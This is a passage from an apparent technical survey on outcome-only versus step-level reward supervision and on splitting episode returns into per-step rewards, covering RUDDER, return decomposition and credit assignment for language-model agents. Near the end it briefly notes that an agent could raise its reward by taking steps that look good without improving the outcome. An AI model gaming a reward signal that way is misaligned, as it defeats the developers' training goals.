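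With separate rewards, the noise at each step would be at most 1/2, and order H²/ε² episodes would be enough for this problem. The gap here is therefore a factor of H². The smaller gap, a single factor of H, compares the worst case for outcome labels with the worst case for step labels, which are different problems. The upper and lower bounds match only up to logarithmic factors, including log|R|. If every step has its own unknown best action, |R| is at least 2^H and its logarithm is proportional to H.

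Ren and Xie extend OPAC to data in which a person has only chosen the better of two episodes. The leading term in the bound on the number of episodes has the same power of H, but its constant multiplier can be very large. If the probability of a choice follows the logistic curve and totals range from 0 to 10, the bound grows by a factor of about 44,000, again because of the flat part of the curve.

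### Exploring when only outcomes are visible

An online learner collects its own data, so it can't assume good coverage from the start. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the condition on the data with a condition on the environment called coverability. Coverability is the smallest number C_cov for which there is a fixed distribution over state-action pairs such that no policy visits any pair with more than C_cov times the probability the distribution assigns to it. With S states and A actions, C_cov is at most SA, but it can be small even if there are infinitely many states.

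The algorithm chooses a value function and a reward function together. It favours a high predicted return and penalises errors in the predicted totals and inconsistency between values and rewards. For each h, it then runs the policy that looks best for h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, so the data show how the outcome changes as more of the new policy is used. With totals between 0 and 1, it needs order C_cov H³/ε² episodes, times a factor for the size of the model classes. This is about H times as many as a comparable algorithm that receives every reward.

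Fitting the rewards first and exploring afterwards can fail. Suppose an episode has two steps and only the action at the second matters. There are two candidate reward functions:

| Candidate | First step | Second step, action a | Second step, action b | Total with a | Total with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False rewards | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

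If the learner has tried only b, both candidates fit the data perfectly. A learner that happens to select the false rewards will keep choosing b and never see the total that would correct it. A learner that chooses values and rewards together finds that the true rewards also fit the data and that a would earn 0.40 under them, so it tries a.

Chen and colleagues also construct problems in which outcome labels are exponentially worse. A hidden direction v is a list of d numbers. The learner picks a direction a from a known set, and the similarity x between a and v equals 1 only if a = v. The episode has two rewards,

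r₁ = (bonus + x + 1)/3 and r₂ = (1 − x)/3,

where the bonus is zero unless a = v. A learner that sees r₂ can calculate x, which shows how close each guess is, and it finds a policy within ε of the best in order d²/ε² episodes. The total, however, is (2 + bonus)/3, because x cancels. Every wrong guess has the same average outcome, so the learner can only try one direction after another. With d = 100, the construction allows about 640 million directions.

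This doesn't contradict the positive result, because every direction leads to a different state, so C_cov is very large. With step rewards, the learner can make up for poor coverability by using the rewards' simple form, but summing the rewards can destroy that form.

### When every step must succeed

All these positive results assume that the outcome, or at least its average, is a sum of step rewards. In many tasks, though, a single mistake ruins the result. The outcome is then a product of step rewards that are each 0 or 1, so it equals 1 only if every step succeeds.

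Suppose each step of the ten-step task has one right action, which earns 1, and one wrong action, which earns 0. Unlike in the combination lock, a mistake doesn't change which states the agent visits. The table shows roughly how many random episodes a learner needs to find the right action at every step. The figures for sums are for a learner that compares the average total of episodes containing each action.

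| Label | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One reward per step | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the rewards | 100 | 400 |
| 1 only if every step is right | 1,000 | 1 billion |

With step labels, one episode is enough to learn the right action at every step, because a 0 for one action means that the other is right. With only the sum of the step labels, the learner has to compare average totals, which are higher by 1 when the action at a given step is right. After 100 ten-step episodes, the standard error of this difference is 0.3, so the learner will usually get all ten steps right. With the all-or-nothing label, there is a 91% chance that none of the first 100 episodes succeeds. In that case, the learner has ruled out at most 100 of 1,024 sequences and cannot determine the right action at any single step.

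Ren and Xie prove that no offline algorithm avoids this. Even when C is at most 2, some tasks with H steps require at least 2^(H−2) episodes to bring the expected loss below 1/8, which is 256 episodes for ten steps and about 268 million for thirty.

They measure the loss of information by comparing pairs of candidate reward functions. For each pair, they add up the expected squared differences between the step rewards and divide the total by the expected squared difference between the outcomes. If two candidates disagree about the right action at one step of the ten-step task, the ratio is 1 when the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. With the all-or-nothing label, the ratio is 512 because the outcomes differ in only 2 of 1,024 episodes. If the highest ratio for any pair and a similar coefficient for planning are both moderate, a version of OPAC needs only a polynomial number of episodes.

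The data policy matters a great deal here. If it takes the right action 90% of the time at each step, 35% of ten-step episodes succeed, and a few successes reveal the right actions. If it does so only 50% of the time, 0.1% of episodes succeed. The state-action coverage measure C changes little between these cases, rising only from 1.1 to 2.

### Step scores calculated from outcomes

Developers can also label steps without human graders by letting a model continue from an intermediate step many times and recording how often it succeeds. This success rate estimates Q, the expected future reward, and many methods use it as the reward for that step. Jia and colleagues prove that doing so can lead to the wrong policy, because adding up Q-values counts later rewards more than once.

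Suppose action a gives a reward of 0.5 immediately and nothing later, while b gives nothing immediately and 0.4 at the next step. The Q-values are 0.5 and 0 along a's path, and 0.4 and 0.4 along b's. Summing them gives 0.5 for a and 0.8 for b, which favors b even though its total reward is lower. The advantage, which is Q minus the average value of the state, avoids this error. If the model chooses a and b equally often, their advantages are 0.05 and −0.05, and the later step adds 0 because it involves no choice. In general, a policy's expected sum of advantages equals its true value minus the value of the policy that produced the continuations, so the best policy also has the highest expected sum.

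### Experiments on mathematical reasoning

Ren and Xie trace the practical debate to two earlier studies. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared outcome and step-by-step feedback at scale on mathematical word problems. Lightman and colleagues (2023) reported that step-by-step labels can give better results than outcome labels on challenging mathematics benchmarks.

More recent work often takes step scores from a trained model, called a process reward model, and combines them with an automatic check of the final answer. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, because GRPO then learns nothing from the outcomes. The table shows how often every sampled answer was wrong for two Qwen2.5-Instruct models on two sets of mathematics problems.

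| Model size | Problems | Before training | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

On these problems, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and all later scores, then compares this sum with the average over all steps of the sampled answers. After training on MATH, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one.

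The comparison doesn't isolate the value of step labels, because the scores came from separate models, including one with 7 billion parameters, and the smaller model may have benefited from a larger model's knowledge. The scoring rule also favours early steps, because it adds the scores of all later steps to each step's own. If three equally good steps each score 0.5, their sums are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and adding more steps raises the early sums further. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step feedback can encourage unnecessarily long reasoning, though not specifically because of this rule.

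When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the outcome reward entirely with step scores, combined into one reward per answer, the scores rose during training but the share of correct answers stayed flat. The scoring model was also less reliable on harder problems, where it gave many correct solutions low scores. Poor step labels can therefore make process supervision look worse than it is, and a strong scoring model can make it look better. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites similar findings by Zhang and colleagues that annotation quality can distort conclusions.

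There is also evidence that models can learn about steps from outcomes alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for their final verdict on a piece of reasoning, then tested whether they could find the first wrong step. On AgentProcessBench, which covers AI agent tasks, accuracy rose by 5.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 4.5 for Qwen3-8B-Thinking and 2.5 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The gains were larger in mathematics, perhaps because an agent can fail by omitting an action or gathering too little evidence, which may leave no clearly wrong step to find.

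### Is the gap statistical or algorithmic?

Jia and colleagues argue that any advantage step labels have in practice probably comes from weak algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes. GRPO supports their view because it doesn't infer which steps of an answer were good, and when all the sampled answers to a question fail, it doesn't make them less likely.

Ren and Xie point out that mathematical reasoning resembles the all-or-nothing task, for which the gap between outcome and step-by-step supervision is statistical and can be exponential. The resemblance is imperfect because a solution with a wrong step sometimes reaches the right answer. The outcome label for such a solution is accurate if the true reward is for a correct answer. If the true reward is for sound reasoning, the label is a false positive, and the two kinds of supervision measure different rewards.

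Which explanation applies probably depends on how often the model already succeeds. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer, compared with 4% of groups of 64. In this case the outcomes contain the information, and better sampling can extract it. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, no practical number of outcome labels will help, and training requires step labels, easier problems or some other source of information. The experiments so far can't show how much each explanation contributes. Measuring this would require training the same model on the same answers with accurate outcome and step labels, using an algorithm designed to infer step rewards from the outcomes.

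## Splitting a total back into per-step rewards

Several deep reinforcement learning algorithms replace the total reward at the end of an episode with a reward for every step, inferred from the totals, so that a standard algorithm can learn from the step rewards. Splits that fit the same totals rank policies equally well, but some make learning much faster than others.

### Why a late total is hard to learn from

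Temporal-difference methods such as Q-learning pass a reward at the end of an episode back only one step per episode. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) calculates that if all estimates start at 0, an action k steps before the end first gains value in episode k + 1, and gains only α^(k+1) times the reward, where α is the step size. With α = 0.1 and a final reward of 10, the estimate for the first action of a five-step episode rises from 0 to 0.0001 in the fifth episode.

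They conclude that the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the delay, except when the agent always follows the same path. On a fixed path, later updates are larger, and an action taken k steps before the reward gets halfway to its correct value after about k/α episodes, where α is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first action of a 1,000-step episode needs about 10,000 episodes. Eligibility traces pass a reward back many steps at once, but they help less over long delays because the update shrinks at every step. With the common decay factor of 0.9, only 0.003% of the update is left after 100 steps.

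The main alternative, Monte Carlo learning, averages the full returns that follow each action. These averages are correct in expectation, but each return also includes random variation from all the later steps. If an action adds 1 to a return whose standard deviation is 10, the agent has to try this action and its alternative about 800 times each to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5.

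### Return equivalence

Arjona-Medina and colleagues avoid both problems by moving the reward to the steps that led to it. They call two decision processes return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Two such processes have the same best policy, because the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. One way to guarantee equivalence is to divide each episode's total reward among its steps without changing the sum.

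This argument requires an undiscounted return. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at the end of a 1,000-step episode has a weight of about 0.00004 in the return from the first step, so moving it to an early step changes that return enormously.

Return equivalence doesn't make a split useful. Leaving the whole total at the last step also satisfies it. The best split for learning gives each step the change in the expected return:

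reward for step t = q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where q is the action value in the original problem under the current policy. After any step, the expected sum of the remaining rewards is then zero. The agent no longer has to estimate the future, and it can compare actions in a state by averaging their immediate rewards. Jia and colleagues' objection to using Q-values as rewards doesn't apply to these differences, because they add up to the original total and count nothing twice.

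The new reward depends on the previous step as well as the current one, so the process is no longer an ordinary MDP. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove their results for a wider class of processes that allows such rewards.

### A key that earns a reward four steps later

Suppose an episode has five steps. At step 1 the agent either takes a key or leaves it. It walks down a corridor at steps 2 and 3, and at step 4 it turns towards a locked door or into a dead end. At step 5 it tries to go further, and it earns a reward of 10 if it is at the door and has the key. All other rewards are 0. The agent currently makes both choices at random.

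| Episode | Expected return after each step | New rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door | 5, 5, 5, 10, 10 | 5, 0, 0, 5, 0 | 10 |
| Key, dead end | 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, −5, 0 | 0 |
| No key, either way | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The agent now earns 5 as soon as it takes the key. It earns nothing for the walk and, if it has the key, 5 or −5 for the turn at step 4. The rewards for the turn average zero, so a single visit to step 1 shows how much the key is worth under the current policy.

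The right split changes as the agent improves. Once the agent always turns towards the door, taking the key guarantees a return of 10, so taking the key should get a reward of 10 and turning should get 0.

RUDDER estimates the expected returns with an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory. The network learns from completed episodes to predict the final return at every step, and each change in its prediction becomes the reward for that step. If it predicts 4, 4, 5, 9 and 9 in the first episode of the table, the rewards are 4, 0, 1, 4 and 0. These add up to 9, but the episode's return is 10, so RUDDER adds the missing 1 at the end. This correction keeps the totals equal even when the network is wrong, so a poor prediction slows learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

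The network could also predict the return without learning anything about the key. If the last state shows an open door, the network needs only that state, and the earlier action gets no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. They reduce it by giving the network the differences between successive steps and by penalising errors in its early predictions as well as its last one.

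### RUDDER's results

RUDDER learned faster than the alternatives in three small tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of temporal-difference learning, Monte Carlo learning and reward shaping. In one task, an episode lasted 20 moves, but only the first two affected the reward. The right pair of moves earned −50 at first and 150 at the end, while any other pair earned 50 at first and nothing later. RUDDER's lead grew as the delay got longer.

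The larger test compared PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games. Both versions received all the games' normal rewards. In the Atari version of RUDDER, the agent blends advantages calculated from the original and the redistributed rewards. The redistributed rewards get no weight if the error in the final prediction is at least a fifth of the largest possible error. The table gives scores at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

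| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Breakout | 430 | 352 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |

Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose the first four games as examples of delayed rewards. In Bowling, the score for a turn arrives more than 200 frames after the throw, and RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. The gain in Solaris is partly due to a late drop in PPO's score. Averaged over all of training, the scores were 1,393 and 1,918.

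Over all 52 games, RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 and PPO in 23, sometimes by a wide margin. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute most of RUDDER's lower scores to the LSTM, which learned slowly in Breakout and created false rewards in Hero. When rewards already arrive promptly, there is little delay to remove, and the agent is still exposed to the LSTM's errors.

### Spreading the return evenly

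*Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) uses a much simpler rule. The reward for a state-action pair is the average return of all past episodes that contain it. This rule requires no return predictor and does not depend on when the rewards arrived within the episode.

In the key example, suppose the agent has seen the four combinations of choices equally often. Episodes with the key have an average return of 5, and those without it average 0, so taking the key correctly looks better. But every step of the walk with the key also looks better, because those episodes average 5 too.

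This average is the U-function that Lancewicki and Mansour use to compare actions. Using it as a reward can favour the wrong policy, because the agent sums its rewards over the episode. Suppose action b always leads to a return of 6. Action a leads to a return of 10 if a good action follows and 0 if a bad one does, and the agent has so far chosen the good one 10% of the time. The average return is 1 for a, 10 for the good action after it, and 6 for each of the two steps on b's path. These add up to 11 for a followed by the good action and 12 for b's path, so the agent prefers b. More experience can correct this, because a's average rises as the agent learns what to do next, but only if the agent keeps trying a.

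Regression on totals doesn't have this problem. A model that predicts 10, 0 and 6 for the three kinds of episode ranks them correctly, however it divides the totals between the steps.

### Regression on random steps

Fitting a neural network to totals is expensive when episodes are long. Each total in a 1,000-step episode requires 1,000 reward predictions. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, therefore predict the total from K randomly chosen steps. If I is the set of chosen steps, T the length of the episode and R̂ the reward model, the loss is the average of

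(total − (T/K) × Σ R̂(sₜ, aₜ))², summed over the steps t in I.

The factor T/K scales the sum up to a full episode, so the prediction is correct on average. It also varies with the choice of steps. Squaring the error turns this variation into a penalty, and the loss becomes

(loss using all steps) + average of T² × Var(R̂) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)),

where Var(R̂) is the variance of the predicted rewards within an episode. The penalty is zero if all steps in an episode have the same predicted reward.

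The split 5, 0, 0, 5, 0 from the key example has a variance of 6. A sample of two of its five steps may contain both rewards, one or neither, so the estimated total is 25, 12.5 or 0. Over all possible pairs, the estimate averages 10, the correct total. The penalty is 150 for K = 1, 56 for K = 2 and 0 for K = 5. A split of 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 has no penalty for any K.

A small K therefore saves computation but biases the model towards equal rewards. With K = 1, the best solution is the average return of past episodes divided by T, which is Gangwani and colleagues' rule apart from the constant. With K = T, the method is ordinary regression on totals. Some bias can help because totals are scarce. If each episode has 1,000 steps, a memory of a million steps contains only about 1,000 totals. A large network can fit them with rewards that are useless for new episodes.

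Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They replaced every reward with 0 until the last step, when the agent received the episode's total reward. Over 30 runs per task, their method with K = 64 generally learned faster and ended with better policies than RUDDER, even spreading and two other methods. A version that estimated and subtracted the penalty did worse in most tasks, which suggests that the bias towards equal rewards was helpful and not just a drawback accepted to reduce computation. However, when they varied K from 1 to 128, larger values generally did better, though the gains became small in most tasks. The exception was HalfCheetah, which has the longest episodes because they never end early.

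The method lacks RUDDER's final correction, so the agent learns from R̂ alone, and errors in the model can change which policy looks best. Ren and colleagues also train with a discount factor of 0.99, so splitting the total changes what the agent maximises. The change probably helps, because the discounted sum of rewards spread over the episode depends far more on the early steps than a discounted final total does.

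Later work changes the regression model or adds knowledge to it. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses a Gaussian process, a model in which similar inputs have correlated outputs. *Latent Reward* (2024) has a language model write code that scores each step on several aspects of performance, and these scores leave out details unrelated to the reward. With several agents, one total covers all of their actions. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides this total among both steps and agents. Its changes to the reward cancel over an episode, so the best policies stay the same.

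### Bags of steps and totals that are not sums

Researchers often use the term "bag" for a segment that receives a single reward. If that reward is the sum of the bag's step rewards, regression works as before.

However, a person rating a stretch of behaviour may not add up the value of each moment. *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological research showing that people give remarkable moments disproportionate weight. The paper tests three other rules for combining rewards, applied here to two bags with the same sum.

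| Rule | Step rewards 1, 1, 4 | Step rewards 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of squares | 18 | 12 |
| Square of the sum | 36 | 36 |
| Sum weighted towards the highest rewards | 11.2 | 6 |

In the actual rules, the first two squares keep the sign of a negative reward. The last row uses weights proportional to e^r that add up to the number of steps.

With the square of the sum, a step's contribution depends on earlier rewards. The running totals in the first bag are 1, 2 and 6, and their squares are 1, 4 and 36, so the steps contribute 1, 3 and 32. A reward model that takes only the current state and action as input cannot produce these numbers, because the first two steps have the same reward but different contributions. With the weighted sum, a step's contribution also depends on later rewards, since a high reward at the end reduces the weight of every earlier step.

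Tang and colleagues' model, CoDeTr, handles both cases with a transformer, a neural network that relates the elements of a sequence to one another. One part predicts a reward for each step from that step and the earlier ones. A second part uses the whole bag to give each step a weight, and training fits the weighted sum of the predicted rewards to the bag's reward. The weights add up to the number of steps, so equal weights are all 1 and give a plain sum.

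To train the agent, CoDeTr labels each step using only a limited number of past transitions. Later steps, which affect a step's weight when the model learns from complete bags, are not yet available. These labels need not add up to the bag's reward, so return equivalence no longer guarantees the right policy.

RUDDER can also handle totals that are not sums, because it needs only a prediction of the final return. In the key example, suppose the state doesn't record whether the agent has the key. A memoryless model with one reward per choice then has to fit returns of 10, 0, 0 and 0 for the four combinations of choices, and the closest additive fit is 7.5, 2.5, 2.5 and −2.5. An LSTM can keep track of whether the agent has the key and predict all four returns correctly.

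### What benchmarks with hidden rewards measure

Tang and colleagues tested CoDeTr on three MuJoCo robots and two tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated control problems. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and each bag contained between 5 and 500 steps, so a full episode had between 2 and 200 rewards. They report that CoDeTr consistently outperformed the alternatives, including the standard control algorithm SAC trained directly on the delayed rewards.

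In these tests and in those of Ren and colleagues, the simulator calculates a reward at every step and the researchers hide it. This lets them control the delay and check the learned rewards against the hidden ones. It also makes the problem easier than many real problems. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the total is a noiseless sum of rewards that depend on the current step, as the regression assumes. Tang and colleagues don't use a plain sum, but they still use a fixed formula in place of a human evaluator.

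Success with running robots is weak evidence that a method can find rare decisive actions. A running robot earns reward for moving forward, so good steps tend to resemble one another, and a model biased toward equal rewards has an advantage. In the key example, two of the five steps deserve all the credit. The games where RUDDER improved performance most are better evidence that a method can find such steps, though there are only a few of them.

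When researchers hide rewards, they can also train the same algorithm on the original ones. Including those results would show how much of the loss caused by aggregation a method recovers. Ren and colleagues list no baseline that receives every reward, so their results rank the methods but don't show how close the best one comes to full feedback. The PPO agent in RUDDER's Atari tests did receive every reward, but the researchers hid none in those tests.

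### Credit for the steps of a language model agent

Language model agents often face this problem in practice. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual setting, in which the agent takes a series of actions, such as searches or tool calls, then gives a final answer and receives a single reward of 1 or 0. Its state contains the question and everything that has happened since, so states rarely repeat. Averages for individual states are therefore little use, and the methods need a model that can evaluate unfamiliar text.

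One group of methods applies RUDDER's idea to models that developers already have. *RED* (2024) uses a reward model, trained to score whole answers, to score the partial answer after every token (a word or part of one). Each token's reward is the change in score. These rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the empty answer. The empty answer's score is the same for every answer to a prompt, so subtracting it doesn't affect their ranking. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also avoids training another model. It divides the reward using attention weights, which measure how strongly a network draws on each part of its input.

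*RREDCoT* (2026) derives RUDDER's best split for segments of a reasoning model's text. Each segment's credit is the change in expected reward from before it to after it. When a problem has a small set of known correct answers, the expected reward is the probability that the model will give one of them. If this probability is 0.2 at the start and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6 after three segments, their credits are 0, 0.5 and −0.1. The credit measures how much a segment changes this model's chance of success, not whether its reasoning is sound.

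Other methods add step scores to the outcome reward. *AgentEvolver* (2025) has a language model label each step good or bad, converts the labels to 1 and −1, normalises them and combines them with the outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, finds no direct equivalent of such language model critics in older reinforcement learning. The labels don't have to add up to the outcome reward, so the guarantee of return equivalence doesn't apply, and an agent could increase its reward by taking steps that look good but don't improve the outcome.

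*T2SPO* (2026) scores each new step by giving examples from the agent's past successful episodes to TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, which estimates how much progress the step makes. Training updates only the examples and leaves TabPFN unchanged. The method had higher overall success rates than reported GRPO baselines on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Because the estimates depend on past successes, they can offer little help with a task that the agent has never solved.

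*VETTA* (2026) divides credit twice, first among the agent's turns and then among the tokens in each turn. In one successful ALFWorld episode, the agent had to look at a book under a lamp. Going to the desk received an advantage of 1.49, picking up the book 2.35 and using the lamp 1.88. Within the second turn, the word "take" gained 0.18 and "from" lost 0.70, although the command used both words. The token adjustments average zero over the full response, including its hidden reasoning, so they leave the turn's average credit unchanged. No true rewards for single words exist to check these numbers against, so the only available test is whether agents trained with them succeed more often.
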